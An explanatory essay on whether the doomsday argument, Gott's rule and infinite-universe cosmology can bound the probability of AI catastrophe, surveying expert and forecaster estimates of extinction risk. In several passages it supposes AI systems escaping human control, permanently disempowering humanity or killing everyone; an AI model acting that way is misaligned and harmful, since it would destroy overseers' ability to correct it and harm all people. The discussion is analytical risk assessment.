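# Can the doomsday argument in an infinite universe bound the risk of AI catastrophe?

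## The doomsday argument and current estimates of AI catastrophe

The doomsday argument is that humanity will probably not last long, because if it did, we would be living unusually early in its history. In 2006, Joshua Knobe, Ken Olum and Alexander Vilenkin argued that in an infinite universe this reasoning applies only to causes that change the average lifetime of all civilisations, not to dangers that threaten ours alone. Whether the argument can bound the risk of AI catastrophe therefore depends partly on whether AI threatens civilisations in general or only ours, and partly on what counts as a bound. AI catastrophe here means human extinction, or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, caused by AI.

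### Urns and birth ranks

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed the doomsday argument in the 1980s. J. Richard Gott later published a variant that predicts how long something will last from how long it has lasted so far. Gerig (2012), in *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds*, uses two urns to explain Leslie's version.

You sit blindfolded before an urn. It is either small, with 10 balls numbered 1 to 10, or large, with a million balls numbered 1 to 1,000,000, and you think the two equally likely. You draw a ball at random and it turns out to be number 7. A small urn yields that ball one time in ten, a large urn one time in a million. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

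P(small urn, given a 7) = (1/10 × 1/2) ÷ (1/10 × 1/2 + 1/1,000,000 × 1/2) ≈ 0.99999

A single draw has taken the small urn from 50% to 99.999%.

Before the draw, the odds in favor of the small urn were 1 to 1. Drawing ball 7 multiplies them by the ratio of the two urn sizes, a million to ten, so they become 100,000 to 1. Any number from 1 to 10 would have had the same effect, because every ball in a given urn is equally likely to be drawn. A number above 10 would have ruled out the small urn.

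The same reasoning applies to humanity if both urns are ten billion times larger and the numbers stand for birth ranks, the positions of people in the order of all humans ever born. Gerig puts the birth rank of people alive today at about 70 billion. On one hypothesis, only 100 billion (10^11) people will ever live, and humanity dies out within the next few centuries. On the other, 10^16 people will live, almost all of them after us. A birth rank of 70 billion has a probability of one in 10^11 on the first hypothesis and one in 10^16 on the second. The ratio is again 100,000, so someone who started with even odds should end up 99.999% sure of the early end. Other counts place us nearer the 100 billionth birth. The smaller total must then be raised to, say, 200 billion, which lowers the ratio to 50,000 and the probability of the early end only to about 99.998%.

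Hardly anyone starts with even odds. Someone who gives the early end a 1% chance beforehand should give it 99.9% after the same multiplication of the odds by 100,000. Someone who starts at one in a million should end at only 9%. The result therefore depends on the probability you already hold (your prior), whose odds the argument multiplies. The multiplier comes from counting people and doesn't depend on any facts about asteroids, pandemics or computers.

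The analogy is also weakest here. Someone drew the ball from the urn at random, but no such draw gave today's people their birth ranks, and it is not obvious what it would mean for someone born in 1990 to have been born in the year 9000 instead. The argument needs a premise that lets us reason as though there had been a draw, and much of the dispute is about what form that premise should take.

### Observers, reference classes and two assumptions

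In this literature, an *observer* is a being that can ask where it stands among all beings like it. The *reference class* is the set of observers from which one treats oneself as a random draw. In the calculation above, the class consists of all humans, past and future. A narrower class would support narrower conclusions. For example, if it included only people born before 2100, we could infer nothing about the year 3000 from our birth rank.

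The *self-sampling assumption* (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if you were randomly selected from the observers in your reference class who actually exist. If N humans ever live, each birth rank from 1 to N has probability 1/N, which lets the urn calculation apply to people. If humanity ends early, the trillions who would otherwise have lived are not in the class, so you assign no probability to having been one of them.

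The *self-indication assumption* (SIA) holds that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number. Gerig illustrates the effect with a story about numbered rooms. God creates one person per room, starting from room 1, and plans to fill a million rooms. If the Devil exists, he stops the work after room 10. You start out thinking the Devil is 50% likely to exist, then find yourself in room 7. Under SSA alone, the Devil's existence becomes nearly certain, just as the 7 made the small urn nearly certain. Adding SIA favours the Devil's absence by a factor of 100,000, because a million people give you 100,000 times as many chances to exist as ten people do. This exactly cancels the evidence from your room number, so the probability returns to 50%.

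Gerig traces this objection to Dennis Dieks in 1992, and its later development to Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock and to Olum, who co-wrote the 2006 claim. For a single civilisation, accepting SSA leads to the doomsday shift unless one also accepts SIA.

### What researchers and forecasters estimate

If birth ranks only multiply the prior odds of catastrophe, those odds must come from another source, which for AI means surveys, forecasting panels and public statements. These estimates differ widely in the outcome and period they cover, so readers can easily compare two that don't measure the same thing.

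The most detailed estimates from AI researchers date from 2023. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a group that studies the course of AI, wrote to around 20,000 authors from six leading AI publication venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%. One version of the main question was how likely progress in AI is to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at any time in the future. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 answers to this version had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% ranging from 0% to 70%. Other respondents got one of two similar versions, one of which limited the period to a hundred years. All three versions had a median of 5% or 10%.

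The mean is higher than the median because a large minority gave high estimates. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

The evidence suggests that the 5% median is not the result of frightened researchers answering such surveys more often than calm ones. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, and respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same median as everyone else. The age of the answers is a more serious limitation, because AI systems have changed a great deal since 2023. Grace ran the survey again in 2024 and in October 2025 described the results as coming soon, but Kauk, writing in November 2026, still used the 2023 answers for comparison. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving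 systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That result cannot be converted into a probability of catastrophe, because a person might want a pause whether they put the risk at 2% or at 50%.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has made forecasts about a different outcome, a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. LEAP is a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests). Its earlier *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. LEAP's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents answers that panel members gave between 19 May and 10 June 2026 for two scenarios.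 In the slow scenario, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers; in the rapid one, by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks.

| Median expert's probability | by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures are conditional, so combining them into a single number requires estimating how likely each scenario is. They also don't measure AI catastrophe in the sense used above. LEAP's definition includes a pandemic that killed a fifth of humanity, even if the survivors rebuilt everything, but excludes a permanent loss of control to machines without deaths. The estimates also depend heavily on the threshold. The same panel's median expert gives a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the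 end of 2050.

Individuals' estimates of the risk reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public post that accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and said that AI could kill all humans. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's post: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger specified both an outcome and a period, which few people do.

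Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists several forecasts that are less precisely defined. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of extinction at 10% to 20% but gives no end date. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes short of extinction. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that same week, gave no percentage but predicted that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment (methods for making AI systems pursue what their makers intend), they will permanently lose control of it.

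The most extreme estimates are much further apart. According to *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, considers it far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. In October, the mathematician Timothy Gowers remarked in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme position in some circles. He declined to argue for any position because he was not certain enough. These people are not a random sample, so an average of their estimates would mean little.

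In November 2026 Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. This agreement adds very little to the human estimates, because the models' answers are probably not independent of them or of one another. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk thinks the figure plausibly reflects an average of what humans have written, further shaped by training.

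### Judgement without frequencies

Shendruk's complaint applies to nearly all the estimates above. Nobody has measured or calculated them, and each is "a hunch with a percent sign". Rain forecasts rest on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash rest on a century of aviation data. AI has never caused human extinction, so there is no past frequency on which to base an estimate.

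Shendruk also doubts that pooling the hunches helps. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and forecasters about threats to humanity, and in nearly every group the estimates of extinction through AI by 2100 ran from 0% to about 75%. The highest median of any group was 4.75%. Shendruk quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters of AI extinction have no special knowledge, evidence or models that make their hunches more credible than anyone else's. Hinton seems to agree in part. Scribner reports that he told CNN in August that anyone who gives such a probability is making "a wild guess". The definitions behind the estimates can also change when people repeat them. For example, Shendruk's article changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030".

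Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that anyone who decides to rush or regulate a technology is relying on some view of the future, stated or not, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guess. The answers also refute a claim people once made confidently, that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Grace recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates that justify closer study.

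This seems to justify asking, but the 5% is still not a measurement, and there is currently no good way to show someone who says 2% that the true figure is 20%.

The doomsday argument is tempting partly because, at full strength, it would make the disagreement among current estimates unimportant. Bayes' rule works with any prior, however it was chosen. If the argument multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 100,000, a person who started at 1% ends at 99.9% and a person who started at 10% ends at 99.99%, so their initial hunches barely matter. If the multiplier is small, or if there is none, the final estimate is just as unreliable as the initial hunch.

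### Ceiling, floor and shift

"Bound" can mean three things here. A *ceiling* is an upper limit on a probability, and a *floor* is a lower limit. A *shift* changes a probability that someone already holds, but doesn't set a limit by itself.

The classic doomsday argument raises the probability of an early end. A birth rank that fits both a short history and a long one is always more probable on the short one, so birth ranks alone can never lower the odds of an early end or set an upper bound on them. They can set a lower bound only if the prior also has one, because a prior of zero stays at zero. For example, given SSA and a multiplier of 100,000 on the odds, someone whose prior for an early end is at least 1% must raise it to at least 99.9%.

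Even a very large shift does not single out AI, because birth ranks favour a short history over a long one, whatever cuts it short. Suppose someone gives 4% to extinction through AI, 2% to an equally early extinction from some other cause, and 94% to a long future. The multiplier raises the first two by the same factor, so the long future almost disappears, extinction through AI ends at about 67%, and the other causes share about 33%. The two-to-one ratio between them is unchanged, and it came from ordinary judgement about the dangers. LEAP's median expert makes a similar judgement, attributing about two-thirds of this century's global catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid. The classic argument also would not raise the probability of an AI catastrophe that left billions of people alive, with descendants but without any say over their future, because such a catastrophe would not shorten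 the sequence of births.

If Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin's 2006 claim is right and AI endangers only our own civilisation, the multiplier is 1, and someone who put the risk at 10% before hearing of the doomsday argument should still put it at 10%. Their restriction removes a reason to raise the estimate but gives no reason to lower it. If AI tends to destroy civilisations everywhere, the restriction no longer prevents the argument from raising the estimate. Under SSA, the size of the increase depends on how much larger surviving civilisations become than those that fail.

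## Gott's rule for predicting how long humanity will last

Leslie's version of the doomsday argument multiplies a person's prior odds. In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a variant that seems to require no prior odds, because it uses only a thing's current age to calculate probabilities for how much longer it will last. If this worked for humanity, it would put an upper limit on the chance of extinction from all causes combined, and therefore from AI.

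### A random moment in a lifetime

In *A grim reckoning*, Gott (1997) recalls visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. His holiday had nothing to do with the Wall's history, so he treated the visit as a random moment in the Wall's lifetime, with a 50% chance of falling in the middle half. Over the middle half, the time remaining falls from three times the Wall's age to a third of it. Gott therefore told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

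For 95% confidence, Gott's rule leaves out the first and last fortieth (2.5%) of the lifetime. The future is 39 times as long as the past when one fortieth of the lifetime has passed, and 1/39 as long when only one fortieth remains. Gott applied this to our species in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, so the rule gives it between 5,100 years and 7.8 million years more. The Copernican principle is the idea that an observer should not expect to occupy a special place or, in this case, a special time.

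A forecast about AI needs the chance of an end within some fixed period, and the same assumption supplies it. Suppose a thing has existed for T years and will exist for F more. The fraction of its life that has passed, T/(T + F), is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The thing ends within t years if F is smaller than t, which is the same as that fraction being larger than T/(T + t). The chance of this is

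P(end within t years) = 1 − T/(T + t) = t/(t + T)

So anything at all has an even chance of ending before it doubles its present age.

### The choice of clock

Humanity's past can be measured in several ways. The table below is an illustration, not a set of Gott's forecasts. It applies the formula to the age of the species, to births, and to the years since 1945, when humans first used nuclear weapons. For births, T is the number so far and t is the number expected in the period. *The Doomsday Argument is Reasonable and Mostly Points to Longevity*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives figures of 118 billion births so far and 132 million a year.

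| Clock | Past | Chance of an end within 10 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the species | 200,000 years | 0.005% | 0.05% |
| Births | 118 billion | 1.1% | 10% |
| Years since 1945 | 81 years | 11% | 55% |

Extinction through AI is one way for humanity to end, so if the rule held, each figure would be an upper limit on its probability. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within the next decade is about 2,000 times the limit from the age of the species and nine times the limit from births, but it could be just below the limit from 1945.

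The 55% ceiling applies to the end of the era that began in 1945, which could end harmlessly, for instance if every country gave up its nuclear weapons. It is therefore a loose ceiling on extinction even if the rule is sound. The species and the sequence of births end together, yet the rule gives that single event a chance of either 0.05% or 10% within a century, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. None of the three ceilings covers an AI catastrophe in which people continue to be born but machines control them.

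Gott's premise favours measuring humanity's past in births rather than years. He asks us to reason as random observers, and a random human is more likely to live in recent centuries than a random date is to fall in them, because so many people have lived recently. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, reports that Gott also ran the calculation with births. With 70 billion births so far, he expected between 1.8 billion and 2.7 trillion more, so the birth rate of the time was unlikely to continue for more than 19,000 years. Gott's upper limit from the age of the species was 400 times longer.

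Even then, one must decide whose births to count. A commenter on the LessWrong post proposed counting only people who think about such arguments. These people began to appear around 1970, and the commenter got an even chance of doom by 2082. The post's author objected that this group is artificial and that it could end because people lose interest in the subject. One must also decide whether to count AI minds.

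### The prior inside the rule

The physicist Carlton Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, accepts that a random observer of an ongoing phenomenon has an even chance of observing it in the first half of its life. But he objects that this holds only while the observer doesn't know the phenomenon's age, and Gott's forecasts all start from a known age.

Caves imagines a prisoner who knows that a timer will release poison gas after 30 minutes. The prisoner wakes to hear it ticking and, unable to see the dial, can reasonably treat every point in the half hour as equally likely. Then the prisoner sees that the timer has run for 20 minutes. Exactly 10 minutes are left, but Gott's rule gives a two-thirds chance of 10 minutes or more, and some chance of many hours. The rule also gives a woman on her 50th birthday an even chance of reaching 100 and a one-in-three chance of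 reaching 150.

Once the age is known, a forecast also depends on how plausible each lifetime seemed beforehand, so Gott's rule must contain a prior. After another critic, P. Buch, pointed this out, Gott specified the "vague" prior, in which the probability density of a total lifetime L is proportional to 1/L. This gives the same probability to each factor of ten, so a lifetime between 10 and 100 years is as likely as one between 100,000 and a million. If a thing lasts L years in all, the probability density of finding it at its present age is also 1/L. Multiplying the two gives a density proportional to 1/L² for every lifetime longer than the present age. The chance that the total lifetime is more than k times the present age is therefore 1/k, as Gott's rule states.

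*Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) illustrates the vague prior with a puzzle from the statistician Harold Jeffreys. A traveller in an unfamiliar town boards the first tram that comes along, which is number 100, and wants to estimate how many trams the town has, assuming they are numbered from 1 upwards. Under the vague prior, there is an even chance that the town has at least 200 trams and a 10% chance that it has at least 1,000.

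Caves thinks this calculation leaves out a step. A thing that lasts a thousand years is a hundred times more likely to be in progress at a random moment than one that lasts ten. Finding something in progress therefore favours long lifetimes in proportion to L, which exactly cancels the 1/L factor that favoured short ones. This leaves the original prior with the lifetimes already exceeded removed, so an observer who learns that the Wall is eight years old can rule out only lifetimes shorter than eight years.

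After this correction, Gott's rule requires an original prior proportional to 1/L² instead of 1/L. The chance that a species ends in the coming year is then roughly one divided by its present age in years. For a species 200,000 years old, this is one in 200,000, and it keeps falling as the species gets older, regardless of any technology it has just invented.

Gott replies that the cancellation works for someone who knows the typical lifetime of such things. He says someone who doesn't should apply the vague prior to the typical lifetime, which gives the same rule. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, agrees that the rule follows if the vague prior describes things already in progress, and calls it the best available guess when one can't identify any relevant time scale. Gott and Caves disagree about how often anyone is in that position.

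*Gott's Doomsday Argument* (Monton and Roush, 2001) called Gott's reasoning self-refuting, but in 2005 the philosopher Bradley Monton added a note saying that it is mostly right in the absence of other information. *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (Kierland and Monton, 2005) defends a more modest claim, that in many circumstances an older process is likely to have a longer future. In its example, an astronaut is on a planet of geysers, each with a clock showing how long it has been erupting. It seems sensible to expect a geyser that started ten minutes ago to stop sooner than one that started ten years ago.

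### Why evidence about AI overrides the rule

Unlike the astronaut, we know a good deal about what might kill us, and Gott allows better information to narrow a forecast. When Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, the rule predicted between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. Gott narrowed this to between 226 and 2,796 days by taking account of term limits and the fates of earlier presidents, and Clinton served 2,795 more days.

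Gott argues that nothing comparable exists for humanity, since nobody has records of how long other intelligent species last. But such records are only one kind of evidence. Olum points out that our species' past lifetime is irrelevant to many of the things that could destroy it. People now have the technology to destroy themselves and lack good safeguards, and that danger is the same however many millennia they took to acquire the technology. Olum also expects humanity either to end fairly soon or to spread across the galaxy and last a very long time, a split that a smooth curve such as 1/L² doesn't fit.

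This applies strongly to AI. For almost all of the 200,000 years that humans have existed, there were no computers, so surviving those years tells us very little about whether we would survive machines that outperform people. The formula t/(t + T) also leaves out evidence about what AI systems can do and how reliably their makers can control them. Bostrom (2002), in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, defends Leslie's version against many critics but rejects Gott's because it omits such information. Bostrom argues that the prior can legitimately come only from an empirical assessment of the threats, so we still need the disputed estimates that Gott's rule seemed to make unnecessary.

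### Representing ignorance with many priors

A defender of Gott could answer that we know so little about these threats that we should set that knowledge aside and start from ignorance. Olum doubts that the vague prior describes ignorance either. Its probabilities don't add up to a finite total without a cutoff, and Gott has suggested an upper limit of 10 to the power of 5,000,000 years. With that limit, a newly built Berlin Wall would have about a one in a million chance of lasting between one and 100,000 years, which hardly anyone watching its construction in 1961 would have accepted.

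*Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (Benétreau-Dupin 2018) argues against using any single prior to represent ignorance. It proposes representing an ignorant person's opinion with a set of probability distributions, an approach known as *imprecise probabilities*. The person should update each distribution by Bayes' rule and accept only the conclusions on which they all agree. With the vague prior, Gott's method gives 95% confidence that the total number of humans will be less than 20 times the number born so far. Benétreau-Dupin replaces this prior with a family of priors proportional to 1/N^γ, where N is the total number of humans and γ can be any number above 1. He writes that the 95% limit grows indefinitely as γ approaches 1, so the set as a whole yields no prediction.

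His claim doesn't quite follow from the algebra. For each member of the family, the 95% limit is 20^(1/γ) times the number of births so far. That multiplier approaches 20 as γ approaches 1 and never exceeds it, so Gott's upper limit holds for the whole family.

The conclusion does hold for a wider set of priors, and Benétreau-Dupin intends to include any prior that declines as N increases. One such prior is almost flat up to a million times the number of births so far and then drops to zero. Its 95% limit is about 500,000 times the births so far, and moving the cut-off further out raises the limit without bound. For someone who can't rule out any of these priors, the rule gives no upper limit on the number of future humans. It also gives no useful lower limit on the chance of an early end, because some of the priors make that chance extremely small.

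Not everyone accepts imprecise probabilities, and a government deciding how to regulate AI may want a single number. It can get one by choosing the vague prior, but the resulting upper bound comes from that choice.

### Plays, presidents and dogs

The rule's record on everyday things looks impressive. On 27 May 1993, the day *Nature* published his paper, Gott noted the ages of all 44 plays and musicals running on and off Broadway. By 2007, 40 had closed, all within his 95% limits. The forecasts for the 313 heads of state and government in power on the same day had proved right for 295 and wrong for 17, with one undecided, which is a success rate of 94.55% of the decided cases.

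Olum attributes the rule's success with the plays to two errors that happen to offset each other. Gott uses an unrealistic prior and also ignores that long runs are more likely to be in progress at any given time. To find a realistic prior, Olum collected the running times of Broadway shows that opened between June 1970 and May 1990. The vague prior predicts equal numbers of shows in each interval if each interval is twice as long as the one before. The actual numbers peaked at 50 to 100 days and then fell sharply. Beyond the peak, the density of running times L was roughly proportional to 1/L^1.7, which is close to the 1/L² that would make Gott's rule correct.

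The rule did badly on young shows. It gives a show four days into its run a 97.5% chance of closing within another 156 days (39 times its age), but in Olum's data the chance was only 78%. Few of the shows in Gott's sample were that young, so this weakness hardly affected his score. The rule works where lifetimes follow the distribution it assumes, and we have no data to show whether the lifetimes of civilisations do.

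The rule also has a good record because its ranges are enormous. In 1993 it predicted that the musical *Cats*, already 3,885 days old, would run for another 100 days to 415 years. Caves suggests looking at the high chances the rule gives to very long lifetimes. When he checked in November 1999, *Cats* was still running, and the rule gave it a one-in-five chance of lasting at least another 68 years. It closed less than ten months later. One closure can't refute a 20% chance, but few investors would have put the chance anywhere near that high.

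Caves also looked for bets that would settle within a human lifetime. He listed 24 dogs belonging to members of his university department, six of which were over ten years old. For each of those six, he offered Gott a $1,000 bet that the dog would not live to twice its age. Under Gott's rule each dog had an even chance of living that long, and Caves offered odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined. By June 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

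Gott replied that the formula applies to a random dog, or to all 24 dogs together, but not to a group chosen for being old. He expected his 95% ranges to hold for at least 22 of the 24. This is right for a mixed sample, and Caves agrees. But it doesn't help with humanity, because we have a single case, know its age, and want to predict its future.

### Forecasts by people in the past

The LessWrong post on the doomsday argument uses births to test how well the rule would have served people in earlier times. For a farmer in Mesopotamia in 2000 BC, with 25 billion people already born, the rule gives an even chance of doom by 219 BC. That date accounts for the rise in annual births in later centuries. At the rate in the farmer's own time, 8.6 million a year, the next 25 billion births would have lasted until about AD 900. Humanity outlived both dates. For a Chinese rice grower in AD 180, the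 even-chance date is 3210, and for a European farmer in 1200 it is 4220.

The dates from more recent calculations depend heavily on population forecasts. Someone in 1965 who expected births to keep growing by 2% a year would have calculated a 50% chance of doom by 2085. In 2005, assuming births stayed level, the date was 2835, and today it is 2919. The post now gives an 8% chance of extinction by 2100, compared with 6% from experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament. According to the post, this agreement is weak support because those experts knew of the doomsday argument and it influenced some of them.

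The Mesopotamian forecast doesn't refute the rule, since forecasts with a 50% chance of being right should fail half the time. Bostrom makes a similar point about Cro-Magnons, who would have badly underestimated humanity's future. If everyone who ever lives guesses that they are not among the first tenth of all humans, 90% of them will be right.

But that 90% comes from counting, and would be the same whether humanity ended next year or in a billion years. It doesn't show whether the people alive today are among the 90% or the 10%. Checking past forecasts is also a one-sided test, because everyone who does it belongs to a humanity that still exists. They can find forecasts that were too short, but never ones that were too long.

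### Copernican arguments that AI risk is low

Some writers use the same principle informally to argue against alarm about AI. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, the essayist Freddie deBoer urges commentators, especially those writing about AI, to assume that we don't live in a particularly important period. His argument, as quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, is that humans have existed for at least 300,000 years, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the decisive events fell within one long lifetime. DeBoer puts that lifetime at 0.33% of human history; the reply corrects the figure to 0.033%, which makes the coincidence look ten times less likely.

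This is the species clock again, and it has the same fault. About 8.3 billion of the 118 billion people ever born are alive now, so a random person from history so far has a 7% chance of being alive today, some 200 times the corrected share of 0.033%. Gott made a related point in 1997 when he observed that most people live in populous centuries and, because people make discoveries, should expect to see many discoveries.

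A low average across all of history also doesn't carry over to a century that differs from the others in the relevant way. Nearly all of the 3,000 centuries in those 300,000 years had no computers, so an AI catastrophe was impossible in them. DeBoer's warning that people tend to exaggerate the importance of their own time is more convincing. It is a reason to be sceptical of someone's feeling that everything is about to change, but it doesn't quantify the risk.

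Gott offers a different Copernican argument against the hope that some current invention will secure a vast future for us. If machines or engineered humans were going to exist for a billion years, nearly all observers would be among them, so he asks why he is "not an intelligent machine." *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (Pereira, 2017) similarly argues that superintelligent AI is less likely ever to exist, using a principle that gives larger minds more weight.

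If this reasoning is sound, it counts against futures full of machine observers, including those in which the machines have replaced us. It gives no reassurance about an AI that is not an observer and kills everyone within decades. In that future, the total number of humans who ever live stays small and our place among them is typical, so by Gott's standard it is one of the less surprising outcomes.

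## Why the argument says nothing about one civilisation in an infinite universe

Leslie's version of the doomsday argument and Gott's rule both treat us as a random draw from a single history, our own. If other civilisations exist and their members belong to the reference class, the draw must include them too. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin show in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* that including them removes the shift in probability towards an early end for humanity in particular. They base their belief in other civilisations on cosmology.

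### Infinite space and repeated histories

In 1981 the physicist Alan Guth proposed that the very early universe went through inflation, an extremely fast expansion driven by the repulsive gravity of an unstable, high-energy state called false vacuum. False vacuum decays at random into ordinary vacuum, and wherever it does, inflation stops and a hot, expanding region like ours begins. In nearly all models, though, the remaining false vacuum grows faster than it decays, so new regions keep forming and inflation always continues somewhere. Cosmologists call this eternal inflation. Each region is an "island universe" that keeps growing at its edges. People inside measure time from when inflation ended where they are, and at any given time on that measure, their island is infinite in space.

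An infinite space has room for infinitely many regions as large as the one we can observe. In *Many worlds in one* (2001), Garriga and Vilenkin argued that only a finite number of different histories can unfold in each. Quantum mechanics limits how finely histories can be distinguished, because two that are too similar interfere and don't count as separate outcomes. In classical physics, a region could be described in ever finer detail, so the number of histories would be infinite. Garriga and Vilenkin divide a region's past into small cells of space and time, and sort the possible contents of each cell into a finite number of bins. Even with the smallest cells that make physical sense, there are at most about e^(10^244) histories. With cells the size of an atom, the exponent 244 drops below 150.

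If there are infinitely many independent regions but only a finite number of possible histories, each history occurs infinitely often. So some regions contain civilisations identical to ours up to today, and their futures diverge in every physically possible way.

Garriga and Vilenkin call their argument "far from being a rigorous proof", and Soler Gil and Alfonseca (2013), in *About the Infinite Repetition of Histories in Space*, attack nearly every step. They object that infinite space is a conjecture, that many specialists dispute the interpretation of quantum mechanics behind the cells and bins, and that the number of bins might grow without limit as the universe expands. The last objection is weak against Garriga and Vilenkin's count, which stops at the present day. The other two are reasonable, but they matter less here than they seem to, because the doomsday argument fails even without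 exact copies of Earth.

Physicists accept inflation more readily than its stranger consequences. In *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026), 50.8% of 1,675 respondents chose inflation as the best explanation of why the universe is so uniform and flat, but only 19.9% explained the constants of nature by selection among many universes. The survey was open to anyone online, so its respondents were not a random sample of physicists, and it had no question about eternal inflation or infinite space. Inflation also came first, with 44%, in *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (Chen, Halper and Afshordi, 2025), a survey of 85 conference participants.

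Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues (2010), in *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end*, argue that it is hard to accept inflation but reject eternal inflation. General relativity implies eternal inflation if even one type of vacuum has positive energy and lasts long enough, and the accelerating expansion of the universe suggests that ours does. Other physicists are looking for ways to avoid eternal inflation. *Breaking Eternal Inflation* (2025) proposes a change to quantum mechanics that would keep random fluctuations too small to sustain inflation forever. *Classical and Stochastic Trans-Planckian Censorship* (2026) examines a conjectured law of nature that, on one reading, allows any region at most a tiny chance of inflating forever. According to *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (2026), many physicists reject the multiverse because it requires so many other universes.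 Knobe and colleagues need only one infinite island universe, but they think it is infinite because of eternal inflation.

### Frequency as a limit over growing spheres

If infinitely many civilisations die young and infinitely many survive, the fraction that die young is infinity divided by infinity, which has no definite value. The fraction you get can depend on the order in which you count. For example, half of the whole numbers seem to be even if you count 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. If you instead count two odd numbers for every even one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, ...), only a third seem to be even, though you still reach every number eventually.

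Knobe and colleagues let distance in space fix the order. They take a sphere of finite size, in which ordinary counting works, and find the ratio they want. Then they let the sphere grow. The ratio settles towards a limit, which is the same wherever the centre of the sphere lies, and they define the frequency as this limit. For short-lived civilisations,

f(S) = the limit, as the sphere grows, of (short-lived civilisations in the sphere) ÷ (all civilisations in the sphere)

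A frequency in this sense equals the physical probability. If quantum mechanics gives a planet in a certain state a 90% chance of losing its civilisation early, then 90% of all planets in that state do. Knobe and colleagues define a randomly chosen observer the same way, by picking one at random within a finite sphere and letting the sphere grow.

### How the shift cancels

Suppose a short-lived civilisation contains N_S people and a long-lived one contains N_L, and let R be the ratio N_L/N_S. The frequencies of short-lived and long-lived civilisations are f(S) and f(L), which add up to 1. Suppose also that R = 1,000,000 and f(S) = 0.9.

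Before you know your birth rank, you should reason as a random observer among all these civilisations. Most civilisations are short-lived, but a long-lived one has a million times as many people in it. Your chance of being in a short-lived one is therefore

P_prior(S) = N_S f(S) ÷ [N_S f(S) + N_L f(L)] = f(S) ÷ [f(S) + R f(L)]

which is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 100,000), or about 0.000009. You should be almost certain that your civilisation is long-lived.

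Then you learn your birth rank N, which is low enough to occur in both kinds of civilisation. Someone in a short-lived civilisation has this rank with probability 1/N_S, and someone in a long-lived one with probability 1/N_L. Bayes' rule gives

P(S|N) = (1/N_S) P_prior(S) ÷ [(1/N_S) P_prior(S) + (1/N_L) P_prior(L)] = f(S)

The odds on a short-lived civilisation were 9 to 1,000,000 before you knew your birth rank. Learning that your rank is low multiplies them by R, which makes them 9 to 1 and returns the chance of a short-lived civilisation to 0.9. This exactly cancels the factor that made a long-lived civilisation more likely at the first step.

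Counting people gives the same answer. Out of ten civilisations, nine are short-lived and one is long-lived, and each has exactly one 100 billionth member. Nine of those ten people live in short-lived civilisations, so if all you know is that you are one of the ten, your chance of being in a short-lived civilisation is 90%.

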